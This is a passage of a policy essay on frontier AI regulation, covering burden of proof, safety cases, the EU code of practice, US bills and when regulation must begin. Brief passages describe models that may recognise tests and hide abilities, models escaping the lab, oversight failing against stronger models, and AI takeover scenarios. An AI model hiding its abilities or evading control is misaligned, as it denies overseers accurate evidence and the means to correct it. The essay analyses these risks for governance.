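The figures also depend on one model in ten being dangerous. If the true rate is one in 100, a single pass lowers the risk to 0.2 per cent and the developer meets its burden of proof. Nobody knows the rate for frontier models, so two experts could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a developer has met that burden.

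Who bears the burden of proof also affects what evidence people collect. If the government has to prove danger, a developer can gain by not looking for it, a complaint that Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell made about evidence-based policy. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to run tests, but also to keep running them until it gets the answer it wants. In the example, a dangerous model has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, so a regulator needs to see every result, including the failures.

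The timing of the proof also matters. Evaluators can test the model itself before release, but before training a developer can only forecast from smaller models, and the forecast may miss abilities that appear suddenly. Yet a check just before release comes too late for some dangers, because by then the model could have escaped from the laboratory that trained it, or thieves could have stolen its weights. A sensible rule would probably require a forecast before training, then stronger evidence before the company uses the model internally, and again before it offers the model to anyone else.

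### Safety cases

Most proposals to put the burden of proof on developers involve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The idea comes from older industries. In July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators set out in writing why each offshore installation was safe, and British regulations have required this since 1992.

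The argument starts from one main claim, for example that a model will not help an amateur make a dangerous virus when people use it through the developer's website. The developer breaks this into smaller claims: that filters catch dangerous questions, that users cannot easily get round the filters, and that staff will notice anyone who keeps trying. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. The argument applies only to the stated setting, so it no longer holds if the developer later publishes the weights, because users can then run the model without the filters.

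Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguish four types of argument for advanced AI:

- An *inability* argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Its evidence is mainly tests of dangerous skills.
- A *control* argument concedes that the model might be capable of one but holds that the surrounding safeguards would stop it. Developers can check this by having a team, or another model, try to defeat the safeguards.
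- A *trustworthiness* argument holds that the model would behave well even if it had the ability and the opportunity to do serious harm.
- A *deference* argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people already have reason to trust.

As models become more capable, developers have to move down this list. An inability argument was enough for early chatbots, but not for a model that has broken into real computer systems. Control arguments rest on fairly ordinary claims about networks, permissions and human supervision, which outsiders can inspect. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because a model that behaves well in every test might do so for the wrong reasons. Deference arguments have the same difficulty, because developers must show that the AI systems giving the advice can be trusted.

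Safety engineers had doubts about safety cases long before anyone wrote one for AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

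Events in 2026 add to this criticism. Any control argument for the tests behind Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents would have assumed that the internet connection was closed, so one wrong setting would have undermined it. Anthropic's first search of its records also missed one of the incidents, which weakens any claim that staff would have noticed a failure in time. Inability arguments have a different problem, because some models can tell a test from real use and may not show everything they can do when tested.

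Safety cases are still useful because they require a developer to state its premises, which outsiders can then challenge one at a time. That is harder to do with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. How well this works depends largely on who challenges the premises. A regulator could pay a separate team to write the case against release and require the developer to answer it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce highly convincing safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. If he is right, the fourth setting, which covers what happens when proof fails, would determine most decisions.

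### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful safety case may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how much this matters in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on very unlikely disasters with very high stakes. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

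P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, and it is often the only figure in a safety report. P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument is flawed, and P(not A) is the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The total risk is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the calculation to one in a billion would hardly help. A second argument based on different premises would help much more. If it were equally reliable and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the total would fall to roughly one in 100,000.

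Even if a safety argument is flawed, the disaster may not happen. For CERN's collider, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), was probably tiny, because most mistakes in the physics would not have made the collider dangerous. That probability is likely to be much greater for a highly capable model that tends to work around restrictions. The formula therefore supports different standards for different technologies, even when their safety reports give the same risk estimate.

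Physicists had to make an argument of this kind during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely implausible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded. They calculated that, at every temperature, burning air would lose more energy by radiation than it gained from fusion. They still considered further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

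The physicists who calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere were right, but weapons designers made a serious mistake in another calculation a few years later. In March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times the prediction. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An estimate of P(not A), the probability that an argument is flawed, for the best physicists of that period should take both calculations into account.

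The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a comparable figure before they build superintelligence. In 2025 he called the probability of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later disputed this account, and the 1946 report gives a margin between two rates of energy flow rather than such a probability.

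Tegmark's own estimate for highly advanced AI is about 90 per cent. It draws on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for which he, Joshua Engels and two colleagues measured how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games. They estimated that if the gap in ability were large enough for the stronger player to win about ten contests out of eleven, oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debating game, but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three.

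Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula gives as much reason to doubt alarming figures as reassuring ones. If success in these games is a poor guide to control in a real laboratory, the 90 per cent is no better founded than a developer's estimate of one in a million. The wartime physicists could rely on well-tested laws about heat and radiation, but nobody has comparable laws for the behaviour of advanced AI. Requiring a figure would still be useful because a company would have to publish the assumptions behind it, but a regulator should not treat the figure as proof.

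### Europe's code: the developer sets its own standard

The European Union has put part of the burden of proof on developers. The AI Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. By April 2026 the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not a signatory.

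Three provisions deal directly with proof. Their wording appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

- Under Measure 4.1, a provider describes and justifies how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin for such things as weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people manage to evade.
- Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.
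- Under Measure 7.2, it gives the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for that finding, together with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

If a provider cannot justify proceeding, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards and assess it again. The duty covers development as well as release. Formally, this places a strong burden on the developer.

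The standard of proof is the weak point, because the provider chooses its own criteria. In the worked example, a provider that accepts a 5 per cent risk can release the model that passed the test, while one that accepts only 1 per cent cannot. For the most serious categories, including loss of control, the code requires measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do, much like the thresholds in companies' own safety policies, but it does not say how dangerous a model may be at each level. The provider must explain why its levels keep the risk acceptable, so the AI Office can at least challenge criteria that look too lenient.

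Recital (g) of the chapter recognises the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. It draws the modest practical conclusion that providers should take account of current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This stops a company from considering only what its present model can do, but it does not raise the amount of evidence needed to proceed.

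Irreversibility has a similarly limited role: it helps determine which risks a provider must examine, but the code does not expressly require stronger proof for them. Appendix 1.2.2 lists it among the characteristics that contribute to making a risk systemic, and describes it as change that is permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right. That is close to the practical sense of irreversible harm. Because the safety margin must be appropriate for the risk, a provider could require stronger proof by widening the margin, and a regulator could reasonably insist on this for irreversible harm.

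The provider also does not have to wait for permission. It must send its report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, but if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore read the full report only after the release. If they find a fault in it, they could still have the model withdrawn if it runs only on the provider's own servers, but it is too late to do so if the provider has published the weights.

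Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. During enforcement, much of the burden of proof returns to the Commission. It must establish an infringement to impose a fine, and it needs a serious and substantiated concern to require safeguards after an evaluation. It also needs staff who can find flaws in a developer's argument. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which suggests they did not expect a small team to cope.

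### American proposals

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. The proposals differ a good deal in who would have to prove what.

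| Proposal | Who carries the burden | What they must show | If the question stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer | That the model merits approval | The developer cannot release it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Mainly the developer, though government evaluators run tests | That the model meets government standards | The Commerce Secretary decides whether to block it |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes ahead |
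| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | An imminent catastrophic risk, before a federal court | The model goes ahead |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations check the evidence. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Of the four proposals, his gives the clearest answer for doubtful cases, because a model cannot be released without approval. It is less useful against dangers that arise while the model is still inside the company.

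The SAFE AI Act draft covers that earlier stage. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues point out, it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

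Under this draft the developer has to meet the standard, but officials would produce much of the evidence. That reduces the temptation to report only favourable tests. The main drawback is that, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

### The FRONTIER Act and the meaning of "imminent"

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the original version of the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on July 23, 2026. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place and, like the original, relies on outside verifiers. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

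The July version requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which judges whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that safeguards meet this test if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer with a very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than one with a model of little use.

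Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), failing the test does not stop a release. The developer must reply within 14 days with the corrections it has made or plans to make, and the verifier then gives its opinion of them. That part of the bill penalises conduct such as refusing access, missing reports and making misleading statements, but not an unfavourable verdict itself. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

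The second layer is the Secretary's emergency order, which can suspend development, internal use or release. The order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in certain ways, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Secretary therefore has to prove that the risk is material, but not that the disaster will probably happen.

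Under this definition, the government might win in the worked example with the same evidence that was too weak under the simpler rule. A 47 per cent chance that a model is dangerous does not show that danger is more likely than not, but it could well show a material risk. Looking only at the first setting would overstate how much the FRONTIER Act favours developers.

The word "imminent" has the opposite effect. It suits a model that is about to help with a cyberattack, but it is harder to apply to a danger that would build up over months, such as a company gradually letting a model run more of its research. By the time that risk was plainly imminent, an order might not help much.

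The bill also shifts the burden of uncertainty from the developer to the government over time. An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, so the developer must hold the model back during the first weeks while the two sides argue. A provisional order can rest on a preliminary determination but expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. This is a reasonable compromise if a few months of testing can resolve the uncertainty, but not if the evidence stays inconclusive for years.

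### Anthropic's draft and White House practice

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI bill on October 16, 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

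A court that had found an imminent catastrophic risk would hardly ignore it when deciding on an order, so a reading in which the judge weighs only the harm of a false alarm is probably too harsh. Under that reading, no probability of danger would be high enough to justify an order. The lack of deference may matter more, because a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the department's experts and the company's. If she could not decide, the model would stay in use.

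Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, because officials could use a power to stop dangerous models to punish companies they dislike, and Hashim describes Anthropic as a target of a "capricious" executive branch. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend its order afterwards, in an administrative hearing and then in court. Acting first is better when the harm would be irreversible, because a wrongly delayed model can still be released later. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws.

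The White House already exercises some control without any of these bills. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the debate shifted remarkably in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and that the shift is clearest in the statements and actions of Trump administration officials. By December, Hashim and colleagues had described the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

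An informal system can begin quickly, but developers cannot know what they have to show or how strong their evidence must be, and a president can relax the requirements for a favoured company. A statute would fix at least some of these problems. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another option that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care lets courts hold a company responsible for carelessness, which gives companies a reason to be careful in advance, but it is of little use after a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue.

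### Who checks the proof

The developer's burden also depends on who judges its evidence. A company that can choose and pay its evaluator will prefer a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made this point about Anthropic's draft, under which evaluators could certify themselves. He expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with licences, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

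Government evaluators avoid the commercial pressure, but there may be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a requirement for testing before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that the government do the testing at first and gradually hand it over if a healthy private market develops. This seems more practical, particularly since companies already have to give some outside evaluator access.

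### "Nobody can prove a negative"

Few serious proposals require developers to prove that a model will never do harm, although opponents of putting the burden of proof on developers often object that this is impossible. The German court in the Kalkar case rejected a demand for absolute certainty, and American food law has used a standard of "reasonable certainty" for decades. Showing that a risk is below 1 per cent in a stated setting is difficult but not absurd, and in the worked example two independent passes were enough to do it.

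The objection is stronger against very strict standards. Ruling out very rare failures takes millions of clean runs, and even then the test may be flawed. For a new and poorly understood system, requiring the near-certainty that Taleb and colleagues want amounts to a ban until the science improves. That may be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a ban. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 does, calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety.

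Moving the burden of proof to the government does not solve the problem, because proving danger is also hard. The government would have to show that an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe, using evidence largely held by the company. If both sides would usually fail, what matters most is which failure does less lasting damage. A developer that fails to prove safety can try again with better evidence, but if a government fails to prove danger, the model may cause irreversible harm before the government can try again.

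This argument is strongest for irreversible harm and should not extend to every AI product. If a chatbot gives poor restaurant advice, the company can correct it the next week, so there is no good reason to require proof of safety before release.

### Licences and incumbents

Economists have long been suspicious of industries that ask to be regulated. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often acquire regulation for their own benefit, because rules keep competitors out. Critics who share this view can point to the largest AI developers. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models early in the debate on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. More recently it endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

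Requiring safety cases favours large companies, mainly because the costs are fixed. A $20 million safety case would add 0.2 per cent to the expenses of a company that spends $10 billion on AI, but 20 per cent to those of one that spends $100 million. Large companies may also help write the standards, and will naturally favour tests that their own models pass.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to hire a verifier only if, over the preceding three years, its revenue exceeded $5 billion and it spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Neither rule is likely to affect a start-up. Large companies' support for regulation also proves little by itself, since they may fear carelessness by their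 competitors or by themselves. Anthropic's draft shows that incumbents do not always ask for strict rules.

Exemptions also create a gap, because a small company can build a dangerous model if training becomes cheap enough. The July bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and even the emergency orders do not apply below that threshold. The bill lets the new regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a new model could fall below the threshold and nobody would have to prove anything about it, even if an equally capable model had needed a verifier's assessment the year before.

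## Finding the last date on which action still works

A licence or a safety audit helps only if it takes effect in time. For planning, the most important date is the latest one on which somebody could start a countermeasure and still have it work. People can confuse it with the date when they can see the harm or the date when the harm becomes irreversible, and so misjudge whether they are acting in time.

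Suppose thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model in March 2028 and first use them for a cyberattack that September. The public sees the harm in September, but the loss became irreversible in March because the company cannot get the copies back. If better security would have stopped the thieves and takes a year to install, the company had to start installing it by March 2027, 18 months before the attack. Harm can also become visible while much of it is still preventable. Doctors could see the harm from asbestos long before many of its later victims breathed the dust.

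### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2020, some people working on AI risk were choosing careers based on when AI might take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that they should instead ask when they would lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He calls that day the point of no return, and thinks it could come years before an AI system controls anything. Someone who expects a takeover in 2040 and trains for a job where they can start to help in 2038 may therefore be too late.

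He gives three examples of how it might already be too late while people still appear to be in charge:

- A company has built a superhuman AI system and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so many people are making money that slowing down is politically impossible.
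- AI is still unimpressive at most things but very good at persuasion. Public debate has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will listen to a warning, or the people who would have given it have stopped thinking clearly themselves.

Kokotajlo credits Toby Ord with making the same point earlier about extinction and the collapse of civilisation. With climate change, for instance, people could pass the point of no return well before they feel the effects. Ord wanted to focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the disaster.

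The second example is the easiest to compare with events. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI infrastructure made up about 0.8 per cent of American GDP and was the main source of growth in private investment, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Many people would now lose money if AI development slowed. But support for regulation grew in the same year, as the bills in Congress and the White House's informal checks show. The pressure Kokotajlo described is real, but so far it has not prevented political action.

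### Does influence end on a particular day?

One reader replied that a point of no return exists only in relation to some way of intervening, and gave the example of a falling ball. If the only available net breaks at impacts above 20 metres per second, the last chance to catch the ball comes about two seconds after it is dropped. If the net can withstand 40 metres per second, the last chance comes after about four seconds.

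The same reader thought that people lose influence gradually rather than on any one day, and that a pessimist would have to say much of it was lost decades ago, for example when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he meant a loss compared with the influence people have now, however little that is. In his original post, he also allowed for a gradual loss over several years, which may have already begun. Another reader pointed out that influence can also grow over time, because people who understand the problem better may be able to do more about it.

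The objection to a single date is correct, but the idea still works if each countermeasure has its own deadline. An international treaty might take five years to negotiate and bring into force, and a national law three. A company can disconnect a model from the internet in a minute. The point of no return comes when the deadline passes for the last countermeasure that would greatly reduce the risk. A government can see that it must start on the treaty first without knowing when that point will come.

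### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason people tend to miss such deadlines. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that by the time they do know enough, control "has become costly and slow". In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. By the time the effects were obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

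Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than rely on better prediction, which he did not think would solve this problem. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He was wary of projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and found those features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has at least the high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His advice would favour running a model on the developer's own servers over publishing its weights. A tax office that followed his advice would keep some staff who can still do the casework by hand.

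Collingridge's remedy fails if the first mistake is irreversible. Learning from accidents has the same limit, as Ord says of threats to humanity's whole future in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*. The remedy is therefore useful for deciding which AI systems to build, but it comes too late for a system that already resists correction.

The philosopher Marvin Croy raised a different difficulty in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. Croy points out that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be trivial. He concludes that people need at least some ability to predict, and that they often have it. The effects of an electric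 car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. Where knowledge is poor, he would make sure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development are easy to correct.

History also suggests that the dilemma is less hopeless than it sounds. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson reviews some forty years of technological risks and finds that societies have controlled many of them well. Some technologies were new but did harm in familiar ways, as with most air pollutants. In other cases, people knew little about the risk but had strong control over the technology. In the 1970s, for example, biologists suspended some experiments that moved genes between organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. A small research community that relies on public money can do this fairly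 easily, although Parson admits that the biologists may simply have been lucky.

Cars also fit Parson's more hopeful account, since countries first put millions of dirty ones on the road and then cleaned them up. He adds that catching up this way works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature along the way. The gravest AI risks don't meet that condition. Parson also lists AI among the hard cases, because the name covers so many different activities that a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones. Training a frontier model is a narrower activity, done by a few companies, and in that respect it is more like nuclear power than like AI in general.

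For hard cases, Parson recommends starting controls early, before anyone knows exactly what form they should take, and letting officials tighten or loosen them as they learn. He accepts that this gives more power to technical experts and less to elected bodies.

### Working back from the danger

Croy's point about prediction applies here too, because setting a deadline takes at least a rough forecast. The calculation itself is simple:

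latest start = date of irreversibility − (time to detect + time to decide + time to implement).

The lead time is the total time officials need to recognise a danger, pass a law and put it into effect. If these steps take 3, 12 and 18 months, the lead time is 33 months. If the harm becomes irreversible in December 2030, officials must begin by March 2028.

It is often more useful to express the deadline as a level of ability than as a date, because people can test a model but don't know when a future disaster would happen. If ability doubles every *D* months and the lead time is *L* months, action must start by the time ability reaches 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the dangerous level. With a doubling every 6 months, a lead time of 33 months covers five and a half doublings, so action must start by the time ability reaches about 1/45 of the dangerous level. If the lead time is 9 months, action can wait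 until ability reaches about 35 per cent of that level.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out, alone, a hacking operation that would take a skilled person 45 hours. With the long lead time, lawmakers have to begin when models can manage a one-hour operation, when many people would call the danger speculative. With the short lead time, they can wait until models can manage a 16-hour operation, when the case for acting is much easier to make.

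Six months is an assumption, but some measures of AI are growing at about that rate, although they don't measure danger. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), written with two colleagues, Kokotajlo's central estimate is that the speed-up AI gives programmers at the leading companies, beyond their normal working pace, doubles every five months.

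### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later. That figure overstates the delay, because the original proposal had no specific rules for such models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. But counting from June 2023, when the European Parliament voted for rules of this kind, the process still took about 38 months.

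If AI ability doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, on top of any growth while the US Congress debated the bill.

The table shows how far ability may have risen, as a share of the dangerous level, when work on a measure has to begin.

| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 21% | 35% | 59% |
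| 18 months | 4.4% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 33 months | 0.3% | 2.2% | 15% |
| 63 months | 0.002% | 0.07% | 2.6% |

If AI ability doubles only once a year, a law that takes 33 months still has a reasonable chance of responding to something people can observe. If it doubles every six months or faster, a process as slow as the AI Act's would have to begin when there was almost nothing to observe.

### How fast a test can run out

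Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, show how quickly AI performance can rise. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. That autumn GPT-5 Pro reached 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 per cent for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rise took 14 months, less than the delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect.

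The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, nearly two in five in total. Scores then rose across the board, and Claude Fable 5 led with 88 per cent. But the correction explains only a little of the rise since 2025. Even if models got every faulty problem wrong, 5 per cent on the old version would be equivalent to about 8 per cent on the sound problems, and 38 per cent to just over 60 per cent.

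If lawmakers had begun when scores reached 10 per cent, in autumn 2025, a 33-month process would finish in summer 2028. A nine-month response would have been ready in summer 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the test. These scores do not belong in the formula, because solving mathematics problems is not dangerous in itself and a percentage cannot keep doubling. But scores on tests of dangerous skills could rise just as fast, and a government that waits for a high score may have very little time left to act.

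### Whose forecast to use

The date of irreversibility is the least certain part of the calculation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on artificial general intelligence. The institute used a demanding definition: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's middle estimate was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a middle estimate of 2047.

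Kokotajlo expects much faster progress. He and his colleagues forecast an "automated coder", which they define as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In his simple version of the forecast, AI already makes programmers twice as fast, and an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain over unaided speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months from mid-2026.

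The next table treats each forecast, for the sake of argument, as the date of irreversibility.

| Forecast | Arrival | Latest start with 33 months | Latest start with 63 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's extrapolation (automated coder) | Spring 2028 | Summer 2025 | Early 2023 |
| Expert panel, 25 per cent chance | 2039 | 2036 | 2034 |
| Expert panel, middle estimate | 2050 | 2047 | 2045 |
| Expert panel, 75 per cent chance | 2065 | 2062 | 2060 |

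The rows are not strictly comparable, because an automated coder is a narrower achievement than the general intelligence the panel forecasts, and Kokotajlo's group assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Still, the deadline varies by decades depending on the forecast, and by only two and a half years depending on how fast the legislature works. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, it is already too late to pass a law at ordinary speed, and only quicker measures are left. If the panel's middle estimate is right, governments could wait another 20 years.

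The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. The institute also asked about a measure from METR, which tests how long a software task AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In early May METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with three hours and six minutes. The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the task length doubled every six months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours around January 2027.

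One surprising result does not discredit a forecast about 2050, and forecasters who expect AGI sooner also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A government that reset its plans with each revision would struggle to finish a law.

### Why cautious planners use the early dates

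Planning for the middle estimate means being late half the time. A government that begins in 2047 because it expects general intelligence in 2050 will have missed its deadline in about half of the cases in which general intelligence arrives this century. Acting too early is the safer mistake, because the government can repeal premature rules but can't undo an irreversible harm.

The comparison of false alarms with missed dangers also applies to deciding when to act. Waiting another year avoids a year of regulation but risks missing the deadline. If missing it would do 100 times as much harm as a year of needless regulation, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of missing it that year is below 1 per cent.

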